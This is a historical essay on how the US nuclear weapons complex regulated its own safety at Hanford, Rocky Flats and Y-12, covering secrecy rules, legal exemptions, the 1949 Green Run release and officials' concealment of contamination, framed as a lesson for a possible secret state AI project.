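# Self-regulation in the secret US nuclear weapons complex, and what it predicts for a state AI project

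## How the United States made nuclear weapons and who oversaw their safety

From 1947, the agency that made nuclear weapons for the United States also judged whether making them was safe. Until early 1975 that agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners. A short-lived successor followed, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has had the role since 1977. The agency owned the weapons plants and laboratories and hired private companies to run them. It wrote the companies' safety rules, sent its own inspectors to check compliance, and largely decided which facts about the work the public could learn. This arrangement, in which the body that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules, is usually called self-regulation.

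Most of the record concerns two plants. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, and Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped it into bomb cores. Both left heavy contamination, and in June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The weapons complex regulated itself for more than four decades and left extensive records. Its history is relevant to how a government would behave if it built the most capable AI systems itself, or directed companies to build them, largely in secret, because such a project might well regulate itself too.

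### From the Army to the Department of Energy

The Army built the complex after President Roosevelt assigned its Corps of Engineers in 1942 to produce plutonium and enriched uranium. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, built its main plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Congress transferred the work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and the AEC took control on January 1, 1947. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian J. Samuel Walker (2000), recounts that the law allowed no private commercial use of atomic energy. The AEC therefore had almost no industry to regulate at first other than its own operations.

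That changed when the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 703* (1954), the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and opened the field to private power companies. The AEC now had to make weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards of that power. Walker calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible", and writes that the AEC gave precedence to its military and promotional duties, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety. In 1956, for example, a group of utilities under Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside reactor experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners granted the construction permit anyway, because the panel's advice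 did not bind them.

Unlike the Detroit project, the weapons plants needed no permit, because section 110 of the 1954 Act exempted from licensing any company that built or ran a plant under contract for the AEC. A commercial operator had to show that it could meet the AEC's safety standards, anyone whose interests the plant might affect could demand a hearing, and the AEC could later revoke the license. None of this applied to Hanford or Rocky Flats. Congress relied instead on the contracts, which required each contractor to report to the AEC, admit AEC employees as inspectors, and obey whatever safety and security rules the AEC prescribed. The Act also created an Inspection Division, whose director the commissioners appointed, to check whether contractors, licensees and the AEC's own staff were following the rules.

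At least once a year, the President had to decide how much special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) the AEC would make, and had to expressly approve weapons production. The AEC had to meet the President's target and also decided how much safety the schedule allowed for.

In 1974 Congress broke up the AEC. It gave the licensing of commercial plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which runs no plants of its own, and the government's research and production facilities to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). DOE took over those facilities in 1977. The historians Fehner and Holl count about twenty organizations from a dozen departments and agencies that became part of DOE, which put weapons production alongside a wide range of energy programs. The breakup addressed the complaint about incompatible duties only for commercial reactors,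 and the agency in charge of weapons production still judged the safety of its own plants.

### Private companies in government plants

The government owned the weapons plants, but most of their workers were employed by contractors. In January 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Dow Chemical Company signed a 28-page contract for the plant that became Rocky Flats. By March the AEC had picked a windy plateau 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver, and production began in April 1952. Dow ran the plant until 1975, followed by Rockwell International until 1989.

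According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, the government reimbursed the contractor for hours worked and materials bought, and added a profit that depended on "subjective performance ratings". It also protected the contractor from most financial risks.

Under these terms, a contractor had little reason to skimp on safety to save money, because the government paid for the hours. It also had little to fear from an accident, because the government covered most of the loss. Its remaining incentive was the rating, which came from officials who were responsible for production as well as safety. Such a contractor would tend to care about safety only as much as the agency did. An outside regulator with the power to fine the company could have changed its incentives.

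The AEC checked its contractors and had every legal power it needed over Dow, but no other body had comparable power over the AEC.

### What Hanford and Rocky Flats made, and what they threw away

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the complex had to manufacture it. At Hanford, workers loaded short cylinders of uranium metal into reactors, large blocks of graphite with tubes through them. Splitting uranium atoms released neutrons, and other uranium atoms absorbed some of these and turned into plutonium within days. The process produced great heat. Eight of Hanford's nine production reactors were cooled with water from the Columbia River, which passed the fuel once, sat briefly in a basin, and then returned to the river. Minerals in the water became radioactive as they passed through the reactor.

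Workers then had to separate the plutonium from the uranium. They pushed the used cylinders into a pool of water and left them there until the most intense radioactivity died down. Trains carried the cylinders to the separation plants, long concrete buildings where crews worked by remote control from behind thick walls. The crews dissolved the metal in nitric acid and extracted the plutonium in a series of chemical steps. Dissolving the metal released radioactive gases, which went up a stack. The most radioactive liquid went into underground steel tanks. Much larger volumes of less radioactive liquid went into ponds, trenches and buried drains, and soaked into the soil. In the mid-1980s Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted 39 active and at least 337 inactive disposal sites at Hanford for low-level waste, and another 35 for transuranic waste, which contains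 elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium.

Records of such releases usually give the amount in curies. One curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second, roughly the activity of a gram of radium. The weight of a curie depends on the isotope. A curie of plutonium-239, the isotope in the core of most nuclear weapons, weighs about 16 grams, while a curie of iodine-131 weighs about eight millionths of a gram. Harm depends on radiation dose, the energy that radiation deposits in living tissue. Older American documents give dose in rads, or in rems if adjusted for the type of radiation. A small release that falls on dairy pasture can give people a larger dose than a large release that the wind carries over empty desert. Scientists therefore need to know about weather, distance and diet to estimate dose from the number of curies released.

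Iodine-131 was the main hazard from Hanford's stacks in the early years. It settles on grass, passes through cows into milk, and collects in the thyroid gland. The same amount of milk gives a child a larger dose than an adult. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so only about a thousandth is left after 80 days. Hanford's managers could therefore take the simple precaution of leaving the fuel in the pool longer, but this delayed the plutonium.

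Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so very little of it decays in a human lifetime. Its alpha particles cannot get through skin, so the main danger is breathing in fine plutonium dust, which can stay in the lungs, bones and liver for decades.

Rocky Flats received plutonium as metal or in chemical form and made it into hollow cores, which engineers call pits and DOE's history calls triggers. Other plants built these into complete weapons. Workers cast, rolled and machined the plutonium inside gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with windows and long built-in gloves. They needed the boxes because of the dust and because plutonium shavings can catch fire in ordinary air. The plant produced the usual waste of a metalworking factory, including cutting oil, degreasing solvents, rags, filters and wash water, but this waste contained plutonium. From 1958 the plant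 burned some of it in an incinerator. Waste that is both radioactive and chemically hazardous is called mixed waste. It later caused considerable legal difficulty because one set of laws covered the solvent in a drum and another covered the plutonium in that solvent.

### Restricted Data and need to know

Classification legally restricts information to people whom the government has cleared to see it. For most government secrets, an official first has to decide that the information meets the test. But Congress created a separate category for atomic secrets, called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 Act, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that anything fitting this definition belongs to the category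 from the moment it originates, so specialists call it "born classified". Officials can only remove information from the category, so a fact stays secret if they do nothing.

The definition makes no exception for information about waste or health. It could cover a figure for the iodine released from a Hanford stack, since a foreign analyst might use that figure to estimate how much fuel had been dissolved and then how many bombs had been made. Congress instructed the AEC to encourage a free exchange of scientific ideas and to keep reviewing what it could safely publish, but the AEC itself carried out the review for most subjects. The penalties encouraged caution, because Congress punished disclosure but set no matching penalty for an official who withheld a fact that the plant's neighbors needed. A person who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face death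 or life in prison. An employee who knowingly disclosed it to an unauthorized person without that intent risked a fine of up to $2,500.

Under the need-to-know rule, even a person with a security clearance sees only the information the job requires. Quist traces the practice to 1940, when civilian scientists on a government research committee adopted it to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves then enforced it strictly across the Manhattan Project. By Quist's account, it significantly delayed the work in at least one instance and allegedly came close to causing an accidental nuclear chain reaction at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. If the allegation is true, secrecy kept the project's own workers from knowing about a hazard next to them.

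At Rocky Flats, even the plant's purpose was secret. Until 1955, according to the Department of Energy, people called it an "atomic plant", which suggested that it produced energy.

### What Congress could see

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, had unusually good access for an outside overseer. The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all AEC activities, and the committee could subpoena witnesses and documents. From 1963 it also reviewed the AEC's entire budget before Congress could appropriate the money.

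Other members of Congress saw much less. The committee did much of its work in closed session, although by the 1970s it held most of its hearings in public. As late as 1974 Senator Stuart Symington, a committee member, sponsored a bill requiring its members to report to both houses every year on nuclear energy, including its defense uses. The Office of Management and Budget recommended that the President sign it, and noted in its memorandum on *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) that the AEC had no objection.

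The committee's view of its job probably mattered more than its access. In a pamphlet about its work, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) described its "watchdog" function as making sure that the atomic program made adequate progress and spent public money wisely. The description does not mention safety, though one of the subcommittees did hold hearings on radiation. The committee listed the hydrogen bomb and nuclear propulsion for the Navy among the programs it had "expedited and supported". Its members in 1974 included a senator and a representative each from Washington, the home of Hanford, and New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos, as well as senators from Colorado and Tennessee. These legislators had clearances and legal powers, but also constituents on the AEC's payroll. The committee could have pressed the AEC hard on waste and exposure, but its political interests gave it more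 reason to press for output.

### The legal exemption and how it shrank

In the early 1970s Congress passed a series of pollution laws, which raised the question of whether they applied to the AEC. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a Minnesota case that states could not regulate radioactive discharges from nuclear power plants, because the Atomic Energy Act gave the AEC sole authority over them. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling the next year.

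The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked like a stronger candidate to oversee safety. The water pollution law of 1972 required a permit from EPA or an approved state to discharge any "pollutant" into the nation's waters, and it listed "radioactive materials" as pollutants. EPA nevertheless declined to regulate the three classes of material that the Atomic Energy Act covers: source material such as uranium ore, special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the radioactive byproducts of making or using special nuclear material. A group of Colorado residents and organizations sued, naming Rocky Flats and a commercial power station, Fort St. Vrain. A district court ruled against them, but the appeals court reversed, holding that "radioactive materials" plainly meant all radioactive materials.

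In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with EPA, with no dissent. Justice Thurgood Marshall based the decision on what legislators had said while they were passing the law, although its wording favored the residents. A House committee had written in its report that the term excluded materials under the AEC's authority. In the Senate, John Pastore, chairman of the Joint Committee, had asked whether the bill would affect the AEC's regulatory powers in any way, and Edmund Muskie, its main author, had answered that it would not. The House had also voted down, by three to one, an amendment to let the states regulate radioactive waste from nuclear power plants. Representative Bill Frenzel, one of the amendment's sponsors, had argued on the House floor in 1972 that the AEC could not protect the public as well as the states could, because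 it had "a dual mission". The House had therefore heard about the conflict of interest when it left the arrangement alone.

After the ruling, "radioactive materials" in the water law covered materials such as radium and particle accelerator products, but not the plutonium in Rocky Flats' wastewater, which the operator continued to regulate. EPA could still set general standards for radiation beyond a plant's boundary, and an executive order required ERDA's plants to meet the same discharge standards that the NRC set for commercial ones. But no outsider could enforce those standards at a weapons plant by revoking its license.

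The exemption ended first for ordinary chemicals. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste, required federal facilities to follow the same waste rules as everyone else, except where RCRA would be "inconsistent" with the Atomic Energy Act. DOE read that exception as a complete exemption for its weapons plants. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave the states no say over federal plants, that DOE had the authority to set its own waste standards, and that RCRA's provisions for access and public information conflicted with the protection of Restricted Data. In December 1982 DOE issued an internal order that followed EPA's hazardous waste rules "to the extent practicable", while maintaining that the rules did not bind it.

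The dispute reached court over Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that made other weapon components. In May 1983 DOE admitted that Y-12 had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. In September the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) sued. Before the court ruled, the Justice Department settled the argument within the executive branch. On February 9, 1984, in *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984), it concluded that EPA had the better reading. If every DOE safety order counted as a "requirement" of the Atomic Energy Act, DOE could have exempted itself from RCRA by writing orders. The opinion kept three narrower exceptions: conflicts with the Act's own commands, such as the protection of Restricted Data; rules that would stop DOE from carrying out authorized atomic work; and operational needs unique to the production of nuclear material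 or components. Later in 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, the federal court in Tennessee ruled that RCRA applied to Y-12.

Neither decision applied to the radioactive materials themselves, which Congress had excluded from RCRA's definition of solid waste. Mixed waste, which contains both radioactive material and hazardous chemicals, was still in dispute. According to *Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities Now Subject to RCRA*, in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a 1987 federal rule gave EPA and the states authority over the hazardous chemicals and left the radioactive part under the Atomic Energy Act. DOE's resistance to RCRA at Rocky Flats became part of the background to the criminal case there.

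### Secrecy, exemption and self-regulation

Secrecy, legal exemption and self-regulation are separate arrangements, although accounts of the weapons complex often treat them as one because all three applied at Hanford in 1950. Secrecy determines who may know about a hazard, a legal exemption determines which laws apply to it, and self-regulation determines who sets and enforces any rules. The opposite of self-regulation is external regulation, in which a body that does not run the activity makes the rules and can impose penalties or stop work.

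The two plants in *Train* show that the three can occur separately. The ruling exempted the radioactive discharges of both plants from EPA permits. But from 1975 the NRC, which had no stake in Fort St. Vrain's output, regulated that plant, and it operated under a public license. ERDA and then DOE oversaw Rocky Flats.

| Activity | Secret? | Exempt from EPA permits? | Who enforced the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
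| Radioactive discharges, Fort St. Vrain, from 1975 | No | Yes | NRC |
| Radioactive discharges, Rocky Flats, from 1975 | Partly | Yes | ERDA, then DOE |
| Chemical waste, Y-12, before 1984 | Partly | DOE claimed so | DOE |
| Chemical waste, Y-12, after *LEAF v. Hodel* | Partly | No, with narrow exceptions | EPA and the state |

The distinction between secrecy and self-regulation matters for drawing lessons from this record because each has a different remedy. Declassifying files does not give outside inspectors the right to enter a building. The Y-12 ruling brought in outside enforcement without declassifying anything, since the Justice Department had preserved protection for Restricted Data, among other exceptions. The 1984 ruling covered only hazardous waste. DOE and its contractor remained in charge of how Rocky Flats handled plutonium inside its buildings, where a fire could start.

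## What declassified documents show about Hanford

Most of what the public knows about Hanford's early releases comes from the plant's own papers, which the government kept secret for about forty years. In February 1986, DOE made public 19,000 pages on the plant's early operations in response to requests from activists, according to the 1995 report of President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). Michele Gerber, later Hanford's official historian, gives a different account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Michele Gerber's Interview* (2018). She says some 25,000 pages came out through a lawsuit that Washington State and the Yakama tribe brought against DOE to keep a national store of high-level nuclear waste out of Hanford. Both accounts may be partly right, and in both DOE opened the files because of outside pressure.

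The pages were full of code words and obsolete units. Gerber requested every document cited in the footnotes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Officials often said they could not find short memos, so she began asking for large works that would be harder to lose. After at least six months, she received an 18-volume history of Hanford's operations that DuPont, the wartime contractor, had written in 1946.

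### Iodine from the stacks

According to ACHRE, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air between 1944 and 1947. It released most of this in 1945, at more than 45,000 curies a month, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993).

In 1943, before the plant started up, researchers at the bomb program's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago warned that iodine-131 could do harm because it concentrates in the thyroid, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, a guide to papers from a lawsuit by people who lived downwind. Scientists at Hanford recommended cooling the fuel for 54 to 62 days before dissolving it, which would have left one percent of the iodine or less. The plant also had a meteorologist's rules on when the wind was safe for dissolving fuel. But Gerber told the National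 Museum of Nuclear Science & History that in 1945 the operators dissolved fuel whenever they needed to, regardless of the wind.

Wartime urgency is a serious defense of that decision, though it is stronger for the spring of 1945 than for the autumn. Gerber explains that releases stayed high after Japan's surrender because the plant still had fuel in process. But by then nobody needed the plutonium within weeks, so the operators could presumably have let the fuel cool longer.

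Hanford's managers hid the plant's risks from its neighbors. When DuPont proposed a practice evacuation during the war, General Groves refused, saying it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project." In 1946 the managers were concerned enough about contamination to measure how much iodine local livestock had absorbed, but they deceived the farmers about what they were doing. Karl Herde, a biologist at the plant, later told the historian Newell Stannard that two security agents took him around farms in the Yakima valley and introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be testing an instrument that measured the health of animals, and held the probe over each animal's thyroid while the farmer was looking elsewhere.

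The AEC then cut the releases without being forced to by an outside regulator. Soon after the AEC took over in 1947, a safety panel it had appointed concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." In 1948 the chairman of its new Stack Gas Working Group wrote that, because the risk estimates were so uncertain, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present." Hanford lengthened the cooling time to between 90 and 100 days and installed scrubbers to wash iodine out of the exhaust. ACHRE found that by 1949 daily emissions had fallen by a factor of 1,000 from their wartime highs.

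This is the best evidence in the Hanford papers that self-regulation could work. The AEC's staff recognized a hazard, set a demanding goal and largely met it in about two years. It probably helped that the main remedy, letting fuel cool for longer, only delayed production at first. Once the pools held a full queue of cooling fuel, the plant could produce as much plutonium each year as before. The improvement was less steady than the 1949 figure suggests. Gerber recalls that emissions rose again between about 1952 and 1955, as production increased and a new type of filter overheated. She remembers 1952 as the peak, which does not fit the totals for 1945, but a smaller second rise is plausible.

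In 1948 the AEC also drafted a pamphlet for the public on how it handled radioactive waste. The Defense Department objected that any account of Hanford's methods for reducing contamination might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. On October 7, 1949, the AEC decided to publish anyway, without specific numbers, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria." The public did not learn the size of the iodine releases until the 1986 documents came out.

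### The Green Run

On October 25, 1949, less than three weeks after the AEC approved that pamphlet, the AEC, the Air Force and General Electric (Hanford's contractor after DuPont) agreed to release radioactive iodine from Hanford on purpose. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and the Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. It had tried its instruments over Hanford in March, but Hanford's controls were by then so effective that the aircraft lost the trail within two miles. The planned release would provide a stronger source.

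On the night of December 2, operators began to dissolve "green" fuel, which had cooled for only about 16 days, and left the scrubbers off. Fuel cooled for 90 days would have gone through about nine more half-lives of iodine-131, so each ton of the green fuel held roughly 600 times as much iodine-131. The scrubbers would have caught an estimated 90 percent of the iodine. Hanford recorded a release of about 7,800 curies of iodine, nearly twice the roughly 4,000 the planners had predicted, along with about 20,000 curies of xenon, a less hazardous gas. GAO notes that a later recalculation put the iodine at about 11,000 curies.

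Jack Healy, the Hanford engineer who drew up the plan, gave a partial explanation in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995). He had intended to use fuel that had cooled for 20 days and did not know at the time that the operators had loaded fuel cooled for 16. Four fewer days of cooling would raise the iodine by only about 40 percent, so something else must also have gone wrong.

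The plan called for dry weather, a moderate wind from the west or southwest, and a temperature inversion, a layer of warm air that would keep the gas at a low but steady height. Healy telephoned the order to start at about ten o'clock. Around two in the morning the wind died, then reversed and carried the gas down the river over Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. Participants disagree about who chose to go ahead in doubtful weather. One contractor official told GAO that the contractor's staff had judged the weather acceptable. Another told GAO that the AEC had been reluctant and the Air Force had made the decision. Healy said he had decided himself and that the Air Force had not pressed him. He was short of time, however, because he had already postponed the run and feared that with more delay the iodine would decay until the fuel was useless for the test.

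Afterward, survey crews found iodine on plants at up to 400 times the level Hanford then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Some animal thyroids held about 80 times the permissible amount. Nobody had warned the people downwind, and GAO found no sign that anyone estimated their doses at the time.

The internal warning about the Green Run came only afterward, in Herbert Parker's report for December 1949. Parker, who was in charge of radiation protection at Hanford, wrote that the risk to personnel had been "negligible", but that the contamination had come close to significant levels and had spread differently from the forecasts. He added that his staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests." Hanford did not repeat the Green Run, possibly because of Parker's objection, though the Air Force could also have lost interest.

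Healy's main defense of the decision was that neither he nor Parker had realized iodine could reach children through milk. He thought the Green Run would never have taken place if they had known. ACHRE accepted that scientists did not yet understand this route in 1949. Hanford's biologists were feeding iodine to sheep at the time, because Parker worried about grazing animals, but nobody made the connection to milk. Secrecy may have contributed, because dairy scientists and county doctors did not have clearances. One who had known about the iodine might have asked what the cows were eating, though no document can settle whether they would have made the connection sooner.

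It is also unclear how much the country gained from the Green Run. An aircraft detected the cloud more than 100 miles away, even in bad weather. Yet ACHRE found no reference to the test in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on intelligence methods mentioned it only in a list of uses of a particular instrument. The AEC instead drew its advice on spotting plutonium plants from Hanford's routine environmental surveys.

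Reporters and citizens found the name "Green Run" in the 1986 papers. In 1989, after several requests and appeals under the Freedom of Information Act, the government declassified most of the AEC's May 1950 report on the test. According to Mark Goodman, who studied the intentional releases, the government did not acknowledge the test's intelligence purpose until 1993. That year the Air Force was still withholding several passages of the report. GAO's staff read them and found nothing to suggest that the test was a trial of radiation warfare or an experiment on people, as some residents had feared.

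The discovery also led Senator John Glenn to ask GAO whether there had been other secret releases, and GAO found twelve. ACHRE recounts that further searches by DOE and the Defense Department raised the total to several hundred releases between 1944 and the 1960s. Most took place at sites other than Hanford, and many were small. ACHRE concluded that the plants' routine operation had often put the public at far greater risk than the deliberate releases had. Hanford fits that description, since the Green Run accounted for about one percent of the iodine that the plant released in the 1940s.

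### Radioactivity in the Columbia River

The river releases are harder to sum up in curies. Most of the radioactivity in fresh cooling water came from manganese-56 and sodium-24, which have half-lives of about 2.5 and 15 hours, so a large release could fade within days. The radioactivity that fish absorbed was a more lasting concern, and Hanford's scientists were studying it within a year of the first reactor's start.

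In 1945 Healy began to dissect young salmon and trout that a colleague, Richard Foster, was raising in troughs of reactor water. *Atomic Bodies, Atomic Landscapes* (McGuffie, 2023) traces the results through the original reports. In February 1946 Healy estimated that the livers, kidneys and gills of the salmon had held 30 to 50 times as much radioactivity as the same amount of the water they swam in. He also found phosphorus-32, which has a half-life of about 14 days, in a lamprey he caught just below a reactor's outlet. Karl Herde, the biologist who had posed as an agriculture official, reported in October 1946 that fish took up phosphorus-32 after about three weeks in the water. Healy later explained to the Department of Energy that the rivers of the Pacific Northwest contain little phosphate, so the fish absorb whatever phosphorus they can get. By the end of 1946, Hanford's scientists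 had evidence that diluting the cooling water in a big river would not by itself keep radioactivity out of food.

The plant then added reactors and ran the old ones harder. Its engineers had calculated the radioactivity in the cooling water from the chemistry of the river, but Healy said the real amount was about a hundred times greater. A film on the reactor tubes trapped minerals and exposed them to neutrons for longer, he said. Operators also had to purge the film with chemicals, which went into the river too. Gerber told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that by 1947 Hanford's biologists were finding twice the previous year's levels in parts of the river, and by 1949 three or four times as much. By the mid-1950s the increases in some fish were far larger.

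In 1954, during a major expansion, Parker warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the river to public fishing. ACHRE paraphrases this warning, so it is hard to judge how strongly he put it. He and others noted that a closure could have a substantial effect on public relations. Other officials worried that figures on contamination would let an outsider work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. ACHRE found that, for both reasons, Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish, and no warning about them, until many years later.

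Hanford's own figures gave its managers some reason to think that closing the river was unnecessary. According to *The Hanford Atomic Project and Columbia River Pollution*, radioactive releases to the river in 1957 averaged a few percent of the maximum permissible concentrations and probably gave people nearby less than a tenth of the permissible exposure. These averages are less reassuring for a family that ate river fish several times a week, and Hanford knew that diet mattered. Gerber describes surveys in which Hanford staff asked fishermen how much of their catch they ate and when in the year they ate it, while the debate over closing the river continued in secret.

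The contamination of the Columbia River was never kept as secret as the Green Run. In September 1954 Parker wrote that state pollution officials had given "excellent cooperation" on the contamination, so they evidently knew something about it. In 1959 he testified about Hanford's waste before a congressional subcommittee. The Atomic Energy Commission sold Hanford's 1963 monitoring results to the public for three dollars. The report identified cooling water in the Columbia as the plant's greatest source of potential radiation exposure for its neighbors, but stated that most people nearby received most of their radiation from natural sources and worldwide fallout. Macuglia (2013) also cites press articles that described the Columbia as the most radioactive river in the world.

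A technical report on sale in Washington, D.C., was far less likely to reach fishermen than a notice at a boat ramp. Gerber found no plain warning to them before 1986. By then the last reactor that passed river water straight through had been closed for 15 years, and there was little left to warn them about.

### Why officials kept quiet

The document that people most often cite on motive concerned medical experiments, not emissions from stacks or into rivers. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood sent H. A. Fidler, an AEC declassification official, a memorandum titled "Medical Experiments on Humans". Haywood asked for secrecy where disclosure might have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. According to ACHRE, doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients during and just after the war, and the AEC had no written proof that the patients had consented. In February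 1947 an AEC declassification officer wrote that publishing one report on the injections could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". A month after Haywood's memorandum, Fidler noted that his staff were applying the term "human experiment" even to routine checks on plant workers. Another officer, Colonel Cooney, replied that it should cover only cases where someone had deliberately put material into a person's body. Under that definition, the memorandum did not cover iodine released from a stack.

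On September 12, 1947, Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, tried to extend the same reasoning to pollution. He proposed that the AEC classify as confidential all documents that gave information about "known medical or public health hazards." Under his proposal, medical papers could be open only if they did not deal with such hazards or with contamination, and would not cause "mass hysteria" or lead to claims against the AEC or its contractors. The documents that ACHRE cites do not establish that the AEC adopted the proposal.

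Better evidence comes from Hanford itself and concerns a different pollutant. In 1954 particles of radioactive ruthenium escaped from the Redox plant, a newer separation building, and settled over much of the reservation. Some drifted as far as Spokane. In *Control of Ground Contamination*, an August 19 memo to D. F. Shaw, Parker (1954) wrote that he intended to instruct the workers "without public release of information." He expected that publicity might be unavoidable because Hanford was about to put up some 17,000 warning signs, so he had a press story prepared in case anyone asked. In a second memo, on September 15, he judged the danger outside the fence trivial. He estimated that if everyone in Richland lay naked on the ground for a day, about 25 particles would touch someone's skin, and probably no more than one would have any effect, at worst a small burn. He concluded that "nothing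 is to be gained by informing the public" of a risk that was probably nonexistent.

Parker also wrote in September that the AEC should make an announcement if there were a "demonstrable hazard" to the public, and he favored telling state officials. His staff tested thousands of peaches and apples and found no particles. They also wanted to test kidneys and livers from local cattle, the organs most likely to concentrate ruthenium, but gave up because they could not get them "without risk of exciting too much comment." Parker then assumed that the hazard was insignificant, since people eat little kidney and liver. He may well have been right, but fear of publicity had stopped Hanford from making a measurement that could have proved him wrong, and no one else was in a position to make it. Classification rules would not produce this result without an operator that decides for itself what counts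 as a demonstrable hazard.

The motives for secrecy about the iodine and the river were more mixed. Herde wrote that news of a regional iodine problem in 1946 would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", but he also mentioned national defense, and he was writing years later. The documents on river fish also cite both public relations and security. Security was a real concern, because the United States was also trying to estimate Soviet plutonium output from radioactive waste. That was a reason to withhold figures that track production, but a much weaker reason not to tell people to eat less fish from a certain stretch of river.

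Hanford was not unusual in this. From 1949 to 1952, the Army scattered radioactive tantalum at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah to test radiological weapons. A memorandum for President Truman's briefing called the risk "negligible" but warned of "an adverse public reaction" if people learned of the tests too soon. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel, wrote that prospectors with Geiger counters must not be able to survey the ground. He later proposed a public announcement, but officials rejected the idea.

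Across all the programs it studied, ACHRE found that officials considered public opinion and legal liability as well as national security in deciding what to keep secret. AEC officials cited these reasons internally but said publicly that secrecy should go no further than national security required. A 1951 executive order limited classification to matters of national security, but ACHRE found that officials also used informal means, such as telling researchers to keep unclassified information from the press. Parker's decision three years later not to announce the ruthenium did not require classifying anything.

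### What the surviving papers can prove

A dated memo is strong evidence of what its author knew and intended. Healy's report shows that he knew by February 1946 that fish concentrate radioactivity, and it is firmer evidence of this than any later recollection could be. Healy warned his interviewers that his memory was fallible. In 1994 he thought Hanford had released 100,000 or perhaps 200,000 curies of iodine during the war and the year or so after it. In 1990 a scientific panel had put the figure for 1944 to 1947 at 450,000, according to a news report reprinted by WISE, an antinuclear information service. The estimate had reached nearly 685,000 by the time ACHRE reported. Researchers were able to correct Healy's figure from the plant's old operating records, but the work took years.

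The papers are a much poorer guide to how typical any one decision was. Historians quote Parker's ruthenium memos for their candor but cannot tell how many similar discussions took place by telephone. ACHRE found papers that referred to decisions to keep the Utah test program secret, but none that recorded officials making those decisions. The released files are also not a random sample, because requesters followed the leads that looked worst and officials withheld what they considered most sensitive. These two kinds of selection distort the picture in different ways.

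Some evidence no longer exists. Healy told the Department of Energy that Hanford began measuring iodine on vegetation in about 1946 and that somebody later discarded that year's results. Researchers had to use the plant's production logs and weather records to calculate much of the iodine that reached downwind farms during the years of the heaviest releases.

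## What outside scientists measured around Rocky Flats

Plutonium stays in the ground, so anyone who could analyze soil could look for it, whereas Hanford's iodine had decayed long before outsiders learned of it. In early 1970 two Colorado chemists reported that plutonium from Rocky Flats had spread over the land east of the plant. The plant's operator had known for years about the leak that caused most of the contamination but had not told the plant's neighbors.

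### Two fires and a field of drums

On the evening of September 11, 1957, plutonium shavings caught fire in a glovebox. The fire spread through the connected boxes, burning their plastic windows and rubber gloves, and then burned the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust. Plutonium escaped through the stack. AEC officials told *The Denver Post* that there had been "no spread of radioactive contamination of any consequence."

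The plant's own staff were less certain. Dow's internal report for that month mentioned possible low-level contamination outside the site, where three of eight soil samples contained possible traces of plutonium, according to *Soil Monitoring and Penetrating Radiation Surveys*, part of a later review for the State of Colorado. Nobody has established how much plutonium escaped. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats* (1996), also a study for the state, put the upper bound at about 0.05 curies, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of 100. Three years later a second team estimated 11 to 36 curies, at least 200 times as much. Rope, Meyer and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of Environmental Data for Historical Public Exposures Studies on Rocky Flats*, found very few environmental measurements from the time of the fire, which helps explain the difference.

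On May 11, 1969, plutonium shavings ignited again, in a different building, and people across the Denver area saw the smoke. The plant had replaced its flammable filters with fiberglass ones after 1957, and the new filters did not burn through. Later estimates of the release range from 0.013 to 0.062 curies.

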